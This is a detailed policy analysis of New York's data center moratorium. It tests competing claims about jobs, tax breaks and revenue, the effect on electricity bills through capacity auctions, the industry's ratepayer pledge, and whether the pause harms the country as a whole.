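*New York's Data Center Moratorium Would Shut Out the Communities*, by the trade association NetChoice, gives the most generous estimate for a single site. It says a typical "enterprise" data center brings $750 million in initial investment, nearly 1,800 construction jobs and 300 permanent jobs at about twice the local average wage. NetChoice wrote it to oppose the Act, before Hochul signed the order, and gives no source or method for the numbers.

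The 1,800 construction jobs are plausible. Company representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a site at the height of construction. The 300 permanent jobs are much harder to believe. The same representatives said that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. At that rate a data center would need 1.5 million square feet to employ 300 people.

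"Enterprise" is also an odd word for NetChoice to use. It usually means a data center that a bank or insurer runs for itself, and most of these are too small for the order to cover. The largest new projects, by contrast, involve enormous investment and very few workers.

| Estimate | Investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice's typical center | $750 million | 300 | $2.5 million |
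| Niagara Digital Campus, New York | $1.5 billion | 550 | $2.7 million |
| JLARC's typical center | $250–325 million | 50 | $5–6.5 million |
| Stream at STAMP, 2025 version | $6.3 billion | 122 | $52 million |
| QTS campus, Pennsylvania | $10 billion | Nearly 100 | $100 million |
| Stream at STAMP, 2026 version | $19.4 billion | 125 | $155 million |

All the project figures come from developers or their supporters, who have reason to be optimistic about jobs. The outlier is the 550 jobs that *Niagara Falls Project Answers the Concerns Behind New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Parlato, 2026), a promotional article, claims for a 53-acre campus in Niagara Falls. That would be more than four times Stream's number, for about a thirteenth of the investment. The campus might attract tenants with unusually large staffs, but the figure deserves little weight without a breakdown of the jobs.

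The two Stream rows are especially useful for comparison because the site and developer are the same. In 2025 Stream proposed 250 MW and 122 jobs, according to Data Center Dynamics. The current version has twice the power and costs three times as much but has only three more jobs, because a larger data center needs more chips but not many more people to maintain them.

The permanent jobs do pay well. JLARC puts average pay for data center employees and contractors at about $100,000 a year. Stream's 2025 application projected $89,000, according to The Batavian, a local news site. Experienced construction workers earn similar pay. A fully trained electrician in Virginia can make about $56 an hour, or $116,000 a year before overtime, without a college degree.

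Investment totals are a poor measure of local work because most of the money leaves the state. In Virginia, 68% of data center investment goes to computers and mechanical equipment, most of it from out-of-state companies. Construction gets about 20%. At that rate, NetChoice's $750 million would include about $150 million of construction.

### One New York project, worked through

Stream's project at STAMP, an industrial park in the town of Alabama, is the largest New York proposal with published job figures. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) supports it. The union's appeal to members, *Act Now*, forecasts more than 1,200 construction jobs a year for five years and 125 permanent jobs.

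Greater Rochester Enterprise, a regional business group, advertises "more than 6,000 construction jobs" in *A $19.4 Billion Opportunity for Genesee County and Greater Rochester, NY*. That figure probably counts each year's work as a new job, since 1,200 jobs a year over five years make 6,000 job-years, where a job-year is one person working for one year. Under this method, a pipefitter who stayed for the whole project would count as five jobs.

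Construction would provide 6,000 job-years of work over five years, which the 125 permanent employees would take 48 years to match. If construction workers average $100,000 a year, they would earn $600 million in total. The permanent staff would earn about $11 million a year at the 2025 salary. The critics are therefore right to emphasize construction when they discuss wages, and a construction union has good reason to want the project even if it employs few people afterwards.

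But not every announced project gets built. If half of projects like Stream's would have failed anyway for lack of a tenant, financing or power, each announced project would provide 3,000 construction job-years on average without the pause. Half is a reasonable assumption, since NYISO expected 41% to 66% of the large loads in its 2025 queue to be on the system by 2035. A project that opens a year late still provides all its jobs, so the pause eliminates only the jobs from projects it drives away for good. If a quarter of the viable projects leave because of the pause, the loss is 750 job-years per announced project.

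| | Construction job-years | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stream's project as announced | 6,000 | 125 |
| If half of such projects would never have been built | 3,000 | 63 |
| Lost if the pause drives away a quarter of the rest | 750 | 16 |
| The same loss across 12 GW of such projects | 18,000 | 375 |

The last row treats the state's whole queue as 24 projects of Stream's size. The one-quarter share is only an illustration, and no developer is known to have left so far. Spread over ten years, 18,000 job-years would employ 1,800 people at a time, a little under 1% of the workers LaBarbera's council represents. If the pause drove away every viable project, the figure would be 7,200 people, or 3.6%. Counting jobs supported by suppliers and workers' spending, at Virginia's ratio, would raise the construction numbers by about 70%. The worst case would be a serious loss for the building trades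 but a small one for a state with about 10 million jobs.

### Few jobs for the power

Supporters of a moratorium reply that New York would give up very little. In June the climate coalition NY Renews (2026) said that data centers "provide limited benefits to working people" while using large amounts of water and raising electricity bills.

Independent research mostly supports critics of data centers on permanent jobs. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in Albany, reviewed studies published between 2019 and 2024 and found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for every permanent one. Critics call the drop in jobs when construction ends an "employment cliff". NetChoice's figures imply six construction jobs per permanent job, well below that range.

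Scott also reports that California, Texas, Florida, New York and Georgia together have 40% of the country's permanent data center employees. That list includes New York, which has very few large data centers, but not Virginia, which has the most data centers of any state. The federal category used for these numbers probably includes office staff at hosting and data-processing companies, who can work far from the computers. If so, New York already has many of the industry's permanent jobs without the buildings the order covers.

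Stream's data center would use 500 MW and have 125 permanent employees. That is 4 MW per job, roughly the electricity used by 3,200 homes. According to The Batavian, the vacuum-pump maker Edwards promised 600 jobs at a 240,000-square-foot factory in the same industrial park. That is one job per 400 square feet, compared with one per 17,600 square feet at Stream.

These ratios matter only if the data center displaces an employer that would create more jobs. STAMP has room for other employers, since Stream would use 90 of the park's 1,250 acres, but it might not have enough power. If the local grid can supply 500 MW to a data center or to several factories, but not to both, the area could lose far more jobs than it gains by choosing the data center. If there is enough power for everyone, the data center's 125 permanent jobs are a gain. Low staffing also has an advantage for local governments.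 Officials in Virginia told JLARC that data centers put less demand on roads and schools than other industries because they bring so few workers.

### Selling land to developers

Fox Business listed land sales among the benefits New Yorkers might miss. Citing The Wall Street Journal, it reported that 96 Pennsylvania households had received more than $500 million for roughly 17,000 acres, an average of about $330,000 an acre. Those numbers can't all be right, because $500 million for 17,000 acres is about $29,000 an acre.

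The acreage mistakenly has an extra zero. Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale* and the buyer's page, QTS's *Data Center Campus*, both put the site at about 1,700 acres. The price was therefore about $300,000 an acre, close to what Fox Business reported and many times the usual price of farmland. Each household received more than $5 million on average. One couple sold 23 acres that had been in the family since the 1970s, and the husband retired early.

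Such a sale is a gain for the area because the money comes from an outside investor. But it is a single payment to a small group of owners, and it requires a large site near strong transmission lines. The closest New York equivalent is Plug Power's pending sale of its STAMP property to Stream, in which the seller is a company. The pause is a greater risk to landowners whose sites no developer has yet chosen.

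### Tax revenue and tax breaks

The day after the signing, President Trump wrote that the taxes and jobs from data centers "amount to LIQUID GOLD" and would now go to other states. Hochul replied that she did not see liquid gold in "handing over taxpayer dollars without conditions". Trump was referring to the revenue from data centers, which can pay a lot of tax, while Hochul was referring to the large tax breaks that states often give them.

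Loudoun County, Virginia, is a strong example for Trump's side. Data centers provided 31% of its local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC, compared with 7% in neighboring Prince William County. Both counties have used the money to lower property tax rates for homeowners.

Virginia's local governments get much of their data center revenue from a tax on business equipment, including the computers, which companies replace about every five years. New York's local governments could not copy this because the state's property tax covers land and buildings but not movable equipment, which is the most valuable part of a data center. They usually negotiate fixed annual payments instead.

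Stream would pay Genesee County, the town and the local school district $285 million over 30 years for its data center at STAMP, according to *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers 'generational revenue' for Genesee County* (Rivers, 2026). It would also pay about $18 million a year in sales tax on its electricity, split between the county and the state. Together, these payments would total about $27.5 million a year, or $825 million over 30 years.

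But Stream also wants $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions, half from the state and half from local government, Orleans Hub reported. The revenue estimates date from February, when Stream put the project's cost at over $11 billion rather than $19 billion, so the payments may have changed. However, the power demand has not changed, and the electricity tax is the larger part of the revenue.

The request has grown much faster than the number of jobs. In 2025 Stream asked for $471.6 million, or $3.9 million per permanent job. In NY Renews' *Let's Tell STREAM, GCEDC, and Apollo What We Think*, opponents calculated $6.4 million per job from a later request of $801 million. The $1.43 billion comes to $11.5 million per job. The tax break per job makes the deal look worse than it is because it ignores construction work and payments to local governments, but it shows how little the tax break depends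 on employment.

Whether the exemption is a bad deal depends on what Stream would do without it. If Stream wouldn't build, the governments involved give up nothing by granting the exemption and collect $825 million. If Stream would build anyway, they could have collected $1.43 billion in sales tax on top of the $825 million, or about $2.26 billion in total. The exemption therefore pays only if the chance that Stream would build without it is below about 37% ($825 million ÷ $2.26 billion). Allowing for interest would lower that threshold, because most of Stream's savings come early and its payments are spread over 30 years. Counting income tax on the workers' wages would raise it.

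The Genesee County Economic Development Center, which considers Stream's application, would earn a fee of 0.75% of the project's cost, so it has a financial interest in approving the project and in a higher cost. The fee would be about $83 million on the February figure, and NY Renews' *April 8 Update and Call to Action* puts it at $146 million for the current version. The agency plans to spend part of the money on public water and other business parks. In *Economic Liberties Applauds New York State Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project complains that technology companies have negotiated such deals "behind closed doors". Scott cites a late-2025 finding by the advocacy group Good Jobs First that 36 states have subsidies specifically for data centers and only 11 disclose which companies receive them.

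JLARC found that Virginia's data center tax exemption brings back 48 cents in state revenue for every dollar the state gives up, compared with 41 cents for its average business incentive. The calculation leaves out the property taxes that counties collect. Virginia gave up $1 billion through the exemption in fiscal 2024, up from $685 million a year earlier, according to Virginia Business.

### Hochul's plan to repeal the exemption

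Scott explains that New York's sales tax exemption for data centers covers equipment such as servers, cooling systems and power equipment, as well as its installation and repair. When Hochul signed the order, she announced that she would seek legislation to repeal the exemption for very large data centers. *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers* (French, 2026) describes her as the latest of several state leaders to target such incentives. The order doesn't change the tax, and the legislature's regular session had already ended when she signed it, so a repeal will probably have to wait until 2027.

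Foley & Lardner warns that repeal could significantly affect the economics of New York projects, including those already under development. By Stream's figures, the extra cost is $1.43 billion on a $19.4 billion project, or 7.4%. This is consistent with Collins (2026), who reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeals could raise costs by 7% or more.

For a developer, that is comparable to the cost of the pause. In the earlier example of a $1 billion project with an expected profit of $200 million, a year's delay reduced the profit to $91 million, and a 7.4% increase in costs would reduce it to $126 million. But the sales tax would apply again whenever the operator replaced its computers, whereas the delay happens only once. The repeal may therefore be a bigger concern than the pause for critics who worry about New York losing projects permanently.

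Developers seem to care about these exemptions. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemptions were a key consideration in choosing a site, and nearly all the leading US data center markets are in states that have an exemption or charge no sales tax. The exceptions, California and northern New Jersey, are small markets given how close they are to technology companies and banks. Companies have an obvious reason to tell a legislature that their tax break is essential, but the pattern across states supports their claim.

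New York's disadvantage would be smaller if other states also repealed their exemptions. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, has proposed ending his state's last one, which would raise more than $25 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). In June, Virginia approved a tax on data centers' electricity use but kept its sales tax exemption, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). Robinson counts 38 to 40 states that still offer exemptions, so a developer leaving New York would have many to choose from.

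If New York's legislature repeals only the statewide exemption and leaves county development agencies free to grant their own, large projects could still avoid much of the tax. Stream applied for its exemption through one of these agencies.

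## Electricity bills and who is to blame for them

Hochul justified the pause largely by citing electricity bills. At the signing she said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", as King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. The day before, Food & Water Watch (2026) and about 100 other groups had told her in a letter that residential rates rose 43% between 2020 and 2025 and that data centers would make this worse.

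Hochul's critics agree that New Yorkers pay too much for electricity but blame the state. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Hochul's Halt of Data Center Construction in New York Is Met With Dismay* (2026), Ken Girardin of the Manhattan Institute says Albany would rather discuss data centers than "what actually sent electricity rates to the moon". He mainly blames the state's 2019 climate law, which he says imposed subsidies for renewable energy, kept new power plants from opening and burdened utilities with huge costs. The article, which is openly hostile to the pause, also blames the 2021 closure of the Indian Point nuclear plant north of New York City and the state's resistance to two gas pipelines from Pennsylvania. Justin Wilcox of Upstate United concedes that some concerns about data centers are valid but attributes many of them to a "self-inflicted power generation shortage".

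In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, an August essay on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, Depp (2026) argues more generally that officials restrict the supply of electricity for years and then, when demand rises, blame the newest and most visible user for the whole price increase. Depp compares this to blaming a heavy truck for the weakness of a neglected bridge.

### What raised New York's bills

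The critics are right that data centers did little to raise New York's bills before the pause. The state's nine large data centers have a capacity of 205 MW, and all the large users that joined the grid in the past decade total about 500 MW. Demand on the grid peaks at roughly 32,000 MW. *Data Centers in New York* (2026), a fact sheet from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes the moratorium, estimates that data centers of all sizes used 3.5% of the state's electricity in 2025.

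It is harder to show that the climate law was the main cause. PSEG Long Island, the utility that serves most of Long Island, compiled DPS figures on typical monthly bills at five New York utilities. Averaging the five equally gives:

| Part of the monthly bill | 2016 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery (wires, maintenance, storm repairs) | $54 | $88 | $34 |
| Supply (the electricity itself) | $36 | $59 | $23 |
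| Surcharges | $7 | $10 | $3 |
| Total, before rounding | $97 | $158 | $61 |

More than half of the increase was in delivery charges. State regulators approve those charges, so the state is also loosely responsible for them, but much of the money goes to replacing old equipment, which would have been necessary even without a climate law.

DPS has estimated the cost of the law. Newsday (2026) reported that climate-related charges on Long Island came to $9.65 a month in 2024 for a home that used 600 kilowatt-hours, or about 6.4% of the bill. DPS put the figure at $11.25 for 2025 and expects it to reach $16.43 by 2029. If the full $11.25 had been added since 2016, and Long Island were typical, the charges would account for less than a fifth of the $61 increase.

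The true share could be lower, since many of the programs DPS counted are older than the law, as it told Newsday. It could also be higher, since the estimate leaves out any increase in market prices when policy closes a power plant. Future charges may also grow. In 2023 the developers of 86 renewable projects asked New York to adjust their contracts for inflation, and the state refused. Fred Stafford has shown from public data that most of them canceled, bid again and won subsidies 20% to 64% higher. Hochul has distanced herself from the law's goals because of rising costs (French 2025, *Climate action costs continue to hit New York utility bills*).

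Natural gas had a larger effect on recent bills than the climate charges did. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of a NYISO white paper, the average gas price at a major Northeast delivery point rose from $2.10 per million British thermal units in 2024 to $4.64 in 2025, and the average wholesale electricity price rose from $41.81 to $74.40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The increase in the wholesale electricity price is equivalent to 3.3 cents per kWh, or about $20 a month for a home that uses 600 kWh. Utilities buy some power in advance, so bills rose by less at first. DPS's estimate of the climate charges rose by $1.60 a month over the same period.

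Newsday reported that Long Island's supply charge rose 3.4% in January, 13.3% in February and 12.7% in March this year, which compounds to 32%. No new data center or climate mandate could have raised the charge that quickly.

Girardin could fairly reply that state policy left New York dependent on gas. Gas plants replaced most of Indian Point's output, and more pipelines would probably have softened winter price spikes. But the price of gas more than doubled in a single year, during which the state's pipeline policy barely changed. The Regional Plan Association, a planning group for the New York City area, instead sees the reliance on fossil fuels as the problem. New York imports all its fossil fuels, so the group expects prices to remain volatile as long as the grid relies on them.

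Wilcox's claim about a shortage of generation has better support. According to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026), power plants with a capacity of 4.4 GW have shut down since 2019, while new plants and upgrades have added only 2.9 GW. Indian Point, which the state and its owner agreed in 2017 to close, had a capacity of about 2 GW and accounts for almost half of the capacity that closed. NYISO says that public policy is speeding up the retirement of fossil-fuel plants, though it also notes that many are more than 50 years old. The state's spare capacity in summer has shrunk from 2,227 MW to 417 MW in less than a decade.

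### How a large customer changes other people's bills

A new data center can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its wires and substations and delivers 1 million MWh. It has to charge $100 per MWh, so a home that uses 600 kWh a month pays $60. Then a new data center uses 250,000 MWh a year and pays the same rate. If the utility needs no new equipment, it can spread the same $100 million over 1.25 million MWh, and the home pays $48.

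Usually the utility does need new equipment. The result depends on how much it costs and whether the data center arrives to share it:

| | Yearly grid cost | Electricity delivered | Cost per MWh | Home's monthly charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1 million MWh | $100 | $60 |
| It arrives; no new equipment | $100 million | 1.25 million MWh | $80 | $48 |
| It arrives; $10 million a year of new equipment | $110 million | 1.25 million MWh | $88 | $53 |
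| It arrives; $40 million a year of new equipment | $140 million | 1.25 million MWh | $112 | $67 |
| It never arrives; $10 million a year of new equipment | $110 million | 1 million MWh | $110 | $66 |

Other customers benefit if the data center pays more than the extra cost it causes. At the initial rate of $100 per MWh, it would pay $25 million a year, so they would be better off if it required $10 million of new equipment but worse off if it required $40 million. But large users often negotiate lower rates. At $40 per MWh, the data center would pay only $10 million, and $10 million of new equipment would cancel the benefit.

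In the last row, the utility enlarges the grid for a customer who then cancels. The home's charge rises by 10% to pay for equipment nobody uses, known as a stranded asset. *New York State E.O. 62* (ISOC LIVE, 2026), an independent summary of the order, lists this risk among the order's reasons for the pause. A contract requiring the developer to pay its $10 million a year whether or not it uses the grid would bring the charge back to $60.

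A data center can also raise bills by using up scarce power plant capacity. Grid operators pay plant owners to be available at times of peak demand, at a price set by auction. Owners state the lowest payment they would accept. The operator takes the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, then pays every selected owner the price of the highest offer it accepted.

Suppose a region's customers need 900 MW, and the owners of 900 MW of plants will accept $40,000 per MW a year. The customers pay $36 million. The owner of the only other plant asks for $100,000 per MW. When a data center adds 100 MW of demand, the operator needs that plant too, and all 1,000 MW now cost $100,000 each. The data center pays $10 million for its share, but the other customers' bill rises from $36 million to $90 million. A company can therefore pay the full price for everything it uses and still raise other customers'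 bills.

In theory, the price increase should not last. If someone can build a new plant for $60,000 per MW, the high price should attract builders until it falls to about that level. The increase persists only if permits, equipment shortages or doubts about future demand keep builders from responding.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The best evidence of this effect comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states to New York's south and west and in Washington, DC. New Jersey's utility regulator investigated PJM's auctions this year. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, give the results:

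| Year of supply | Price per MW per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) |

New Jersey's average electricity bills rose 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of these prices. Lahvis and colleagues call data centers the main cause of the region's current risk of shortages.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers add to costs by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without them. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction, and for $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion in the last four. These estimates are probably too low, because prices would have risen further without the price caps. But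 PJM (2026) cautions that customers will pay less than $16.4 billion, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. PJM normally buys capacity about three years ahead, based on forecasts. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion, according to another Utility Dive article, and customers will pay that from June 2027 whether or not the data centers open on time. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports the same finding as a 61% price increase from forecast data centers and only 4% from existing ones. Forecast data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of the $47 billion total cost of capacity in three auctions, but the *Watchdog* headline says the forecasts cost customers the full $47 billion over three years.

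Capacity is only one part of a bill. Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers added $10.48 per MWh to capacity costs in PJM from January to July this year, or 9% of the wholesale price. That is about $6 a month for a home that uses 600 kWh. The total wholesale price rose by $37 per MWh over the year before, so capacity costs from data centers explain at most 28% of the increase. The figure leaves out data centers' effect on energy and transmission prices, which the monitor considers significant.

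New York will probably see a milder version of this. NYISO holds its capacity auctions shortly before each season, so speculative data centers have less influence on its prices. A large data center that opens would still tighten the market.

### Virginia and the national figures

In Virginia, JLARC found that electricity demand was nearly flat from 2006 to 2020 but would double within ten years if nothing limited it, mostly because of data centers. Commercial Observer quotes JLARC as saying that building enough power plants and lines for even half of that growth would be "very difficult to achieve". JLARC concluded that data centers were paying their share of costs at the time but that the growth would probably raise costs for all customers. It estimated that a typical household would pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation.

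National studies are more favorable to data centers. Depp cites an Electric Power Research Institute finding that greater electricity sales coincided with slightly lower retail rates between 2015 and 2024. This fits the cost-sharing example, but it is only a correlation. Large users prefer places with cheap electricity, which would produce the same pattern even if they did nothing to lower rates. The country also had spare power plants for most of that decade.

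Depp also cites a 2026 report by the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), which found no quantitative evidence that other customers had systematically subsidized data centers. Four Amazon facilities paid their utilities an average of $3.4 million a year more than they cost to serve. Spread over a million customers, that would save each of them $3.40 a year. The Data Center Coalition paid for the report, and E3 warns that the research is too limited to predict what will happen next. The finding also concerns whether data centers cover the cost of serving them. In the capacity example, a data center covers that cost, yet its neighbors' bills more than double.

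Juan Arias of the real-estate data company CoStar told Commercial Observer that US electricity prices stayed at 14 or 15 cents per kWh for over a decade. In the last four or five years, he said, they have risen by 7% a year above inflation to nearly 20 cents, largely because of the cost of building new capacity for data centers.

The official figures don't support this. The US Energy Information Administration puts the average residential price at about 13.2 cents in 2020 and 16.5 cents in 2024. That is a 25% increase, while consumer prices rose by about 21%, so electricity outpaced inflation by less than 1% a year. Arias' own numbers don't support the claim either, because going from 14.5 to 20 cents in five years is growth of 6.6% a year *before* subtracting inflation. Electricity prices did outpace inflation by more in 2025. But new construction explains little of the increase in PJM's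 capacity costs, since new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW in its latest auction. Most of the extra money went to existing plants.

### Why both sides can be right

E3 estimated that growth in peak demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of PJM's first big price jump. It attributed the rest to plant closures, supply problems and changes in market rules. Depp treats this as evidence against blaming data centers. But the jump might not have happened without both sets of causes, in which case no way of dividing the blame is entirely satisfactory.

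The capacity example shows why. Suppose the region had one more 100 MW plant that would accept $40,000 per MW, until the state closed it:

| | Cheap capacity | Capacity needed | Price per MW | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant open, no data center | 1,000 MW | 900 MW | $40,000 | $36 million |
| Plant closed, no data center | 900 MW | 900 MW | $40,000 | $36 million |
| Plant open, data center arrives | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | $40,000 | $36 million |
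| Plant closed, data center arrives | 900 MW | 1,000 MW | $100,000 | $90 million |

Neither the data center nor the plant closure raises the price alone. In the last row, the whole auction costs $100 million, including the data center's share. By the market monitor's method, the data center would account for $64 million of that, since the auction would cost $36 million without it, and the plant closure would account for $60 million. The two add up to more than the total, so closures and red tape could have caused more than 54% of PJM's costs even though the monitor found that data centers caused 46%.

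Power plant closures have used up most of New York's spare capacity, leaving 417 MW in summer. Stream's proposed data center in western New York would use 500 MW. State policy may therefore have raised past bills and also made future bills more sensitive to data centers. If so, the critics' account of past bills is a reason to worry about new demand.

The amount of new demand is uncertain. Food & Water Watch and its allies warn that the proposed data centers would use twice as much energy as all the state's households. That is about right if developers build all 12 GW in the queue and the data centers run at full power all year, using about 105 million MWh. NYISO expects large users, including factories, to add just over 2,500 MW of demand by 2035, or at most 22 million MWh a year. NYISO's most urgent concerns are in New York City and on Long Island, but many of the large proposals are far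 upstate, so a statewide pause also stops some projects that would do little to worsen the downstate shortage.

Depp's best point is that a moratorium "build[s] no generators" and does not shorten any permit process. The pause can only delay demand, and a year is too short to build a large power plant. Keeping large new users off a strained grid until it is upgraded can still make sense, but the delay helps ratepayers only if New York uses it to add supply or decide who pays.

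If the data centers moved to Pennsylvania, they would still raise prices in PJM, the regional grid that includes the state. New Yorkers would pay some of the increase because New York imports power from PJM, but Pennsylvanians would pay most of it. Depp is right that relocation doesn't solve the national problem, but Hochul's responsibility is New York's bills.

### What the technology companies have pledged

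Critics also argue that the pause is unnecessary because technology companies have promised to pay their own way, according to WSHU. It also reported that Amy Bos of NetChoice said other states had already shown how to protect customers without halting investment.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026), they made five commitments:

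- to build, bring or buy new generation for all their needs
- to pay for upgrades to the lines that deliver it
- to negotiate separate rates under which they pay for the power they reserve even if they don't use it
- to fund local job training
- to coordinate their backup generators with grid operators

As written, these terms cover most of the risks. The first addresses scarcity, the second the cost of new equipment, and the third the risk that an expected customer never arrives. The text President Trump issued goes further, stating that the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs (Federal Register, 2026).

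But the pledge is voluntary. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) has two operative clauses, one declaring the pledge national policy and the other recording that seven companies accepted it. Neither creates a penalty or lets a regulator enforce the terms. Energy market experts doubted from the first day that the pledge would protect households, as Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*.

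Bowring told Utility Dive that companies cannot meet the pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centers buy capacity in the same auction as everyone else and so raise the price for everyone. He wants them to bring their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction. A data center can also often open before the power plant meant to supply it. Until the plant opens, the data center draws on capacity that other customers need.

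The pledge also fits New York's projects poorly. Stream and TeraWulf, which are developing two of the most prominent projects, were not among the seven signers, and neither was Anthropic, TeraWulf's tenant in Kentucky. In July the administration extended the pledge to utilities, data center developers and governors. The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects reactions from many utilities but none from a developer. In it, the president of National Grid, which serves much of upstate New York, says that "the right planning, infrastructure investments and regulatory frameworks" can make new demand good for existing customers, but New York is still writing its own framework. State regulators also have to approve the separate rates that the companies promised to negotiate.

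### The Grid Acceleration Fund

Hochul has proposed a counterpart to the pledge, the New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which developers would pay into. According to ISOC LIVE, it could require data centers to contribute money upfront for grid improvements, cut power use when the grid is strained, support new clean energy and pay into an insurance pool. It could also protect other customers if a project is late, changes size or fails. The law firm Thompson Hine, in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), likewise tells developers they could have to help pay for protection against stranded assets.

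In the cost-sharing example, an upfront payment for the new equipment would keep the home's charge at $60 if the data center never arrived. The payment wouldn't fix a shortage of power plants. To address that shortage, the order lets DPS evaluate whether data centers should have to fund new clean generation or batteries.

The Free Beacon's article describes the fund as a way to "shake down" companies. That description is unfair where the fund would recover costs that data centers cause, which Depp also wants them to pay. It is more justified as a criticism of the suggestion that the fund could support "energy affordability" generally, because data centers would then be paying for problems they didn't create.

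For now the fund is no more binding than the pledge, because the order only tells DPS to *consider* one. Developers would have to comply if the Public Service Commission adopted it. *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* reported in October that the state had announced no rates, formulas or starting dates. The commission was also working on a rule that would require data centers to supply their own energy or pay a premium for grid power.

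In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Assemblymember Anna Kelles calls the fund a step toward protecting ratepayers and says the Act, with its separate electric rate for data centers, goes further. The Act was still on its way to the governor's desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

Under the order, the pause can end before the fund or new rates are in place, so DEC could resume issuing permits before New York has decided who pays for the grid.

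## The claim that the pause harms the whole country

Several think tanks call the pause a national loss, although if a developer builds in Pennsylvania instead, New York loses jobs and tax revenue but the United States still gets the data center. R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* makes the fullest case. It predicts lost jobs and taxes, and also argues that AI investment is driving the economy, that Europe's technology rules and America's record on fracking and nuclear power are warnings, that New Yorkers may get worse online services, and that the pause helps China.

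ITIF (2026) issued a shorter statement the day after the signing. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, said AI infrastructure "will be built somewhere" and the country will fall behind if it doesn't build the data centers it needs. He said Americans should want them at home, "rather than pushing that investment overseas".

Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, said on a Goldman Sachs podcast, "Build that damn data center in America," and warned that Americans could otherwise pay foreign countries tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The Washington Free Beacon contrasts these remarks with Hochul's decision, but the podcast came out on July 9, five days before she signed the order. Griffin was also comparing America with foreign countries rather than New York with other states such as Virginia.

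### When a state's loss becomes a national one

The claim that data centers "will be built somewhere" explains how New York could lose from the pause, but it also suggests that the country might not. Goldwater Institute's *New York Shouldn't Run from the Data Center Future* (2026) has the same problem. It predicts that hostility to data centers will "simply move the investment, jobs and infrastructure somewhere else", then ends by asking whether America will build the future "here". If the projects move to another state, such as Ohio, they will still be built in America.

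The country loses only if at least one of these things also happens:

- Other states copy the pause.
- Other states lack the power, land or workers to take the projects that leave.
- Developers take the projects abroad.

Castro and Griffin both warn about projects going abroad, but neither names a New York project that might. Developers with New York projects have been investing in Texas and Kentucky, and an American company looking for a new site can try dozens of other states before looking abroad. Justin Wilcox of Upstate United, who opposes the pause, said in a statement that developers are "far more likely" to approach states like Virginia and Texas anyway.

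A shortage of sites elsewhere is the most plausible of the three, though the critics barely discuss it. In Texas, large users are waiting for about 226 GW of power. If the state's grid can connect only so many each year, a project that moves there from New York may get power only by delaying another project. Texas would then build no more than it would have anyway, and the country would lose whatever New York's grid could have supplied. That amount is limited because New York has little spare generating capacity.

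### Europe, fracking and nuclear power

R Street's historical comparisons are useful for testing this logic, because they involve different kinds of restriction.

New York banned fracking, a method of releasing gas from shale rock, about a decade ago. R Street says the ban made the state poorer and more dependent on its neighbors. The same shale formation extends into Pennsylvania, and the Free Beacon complains that companies now produce the gas "just across the border" instead. The ban is a good precedent for harm to New York but a poor one for harm to the country, whose gas production has grown by more than a third since then. The comparison also understates one risk to New York, because the state could still extract its gas if it lifted the ban, but a data center that opens in Ohio will probably stay there.

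Nuclear power is a better example of national harm. R Street blames federal and state over-regulation for holding the industry back for half a century. Cheap gas and construction overruns also hurt the industry, but regulation could slow it nationwide because every commercial reactor needs a federal license. Developers can avoid New York's order by building in another state. The closer equivalent is the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause new data centers nationwide. According to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, their pause would end only after Congress passed sweeping AI safety legislation.

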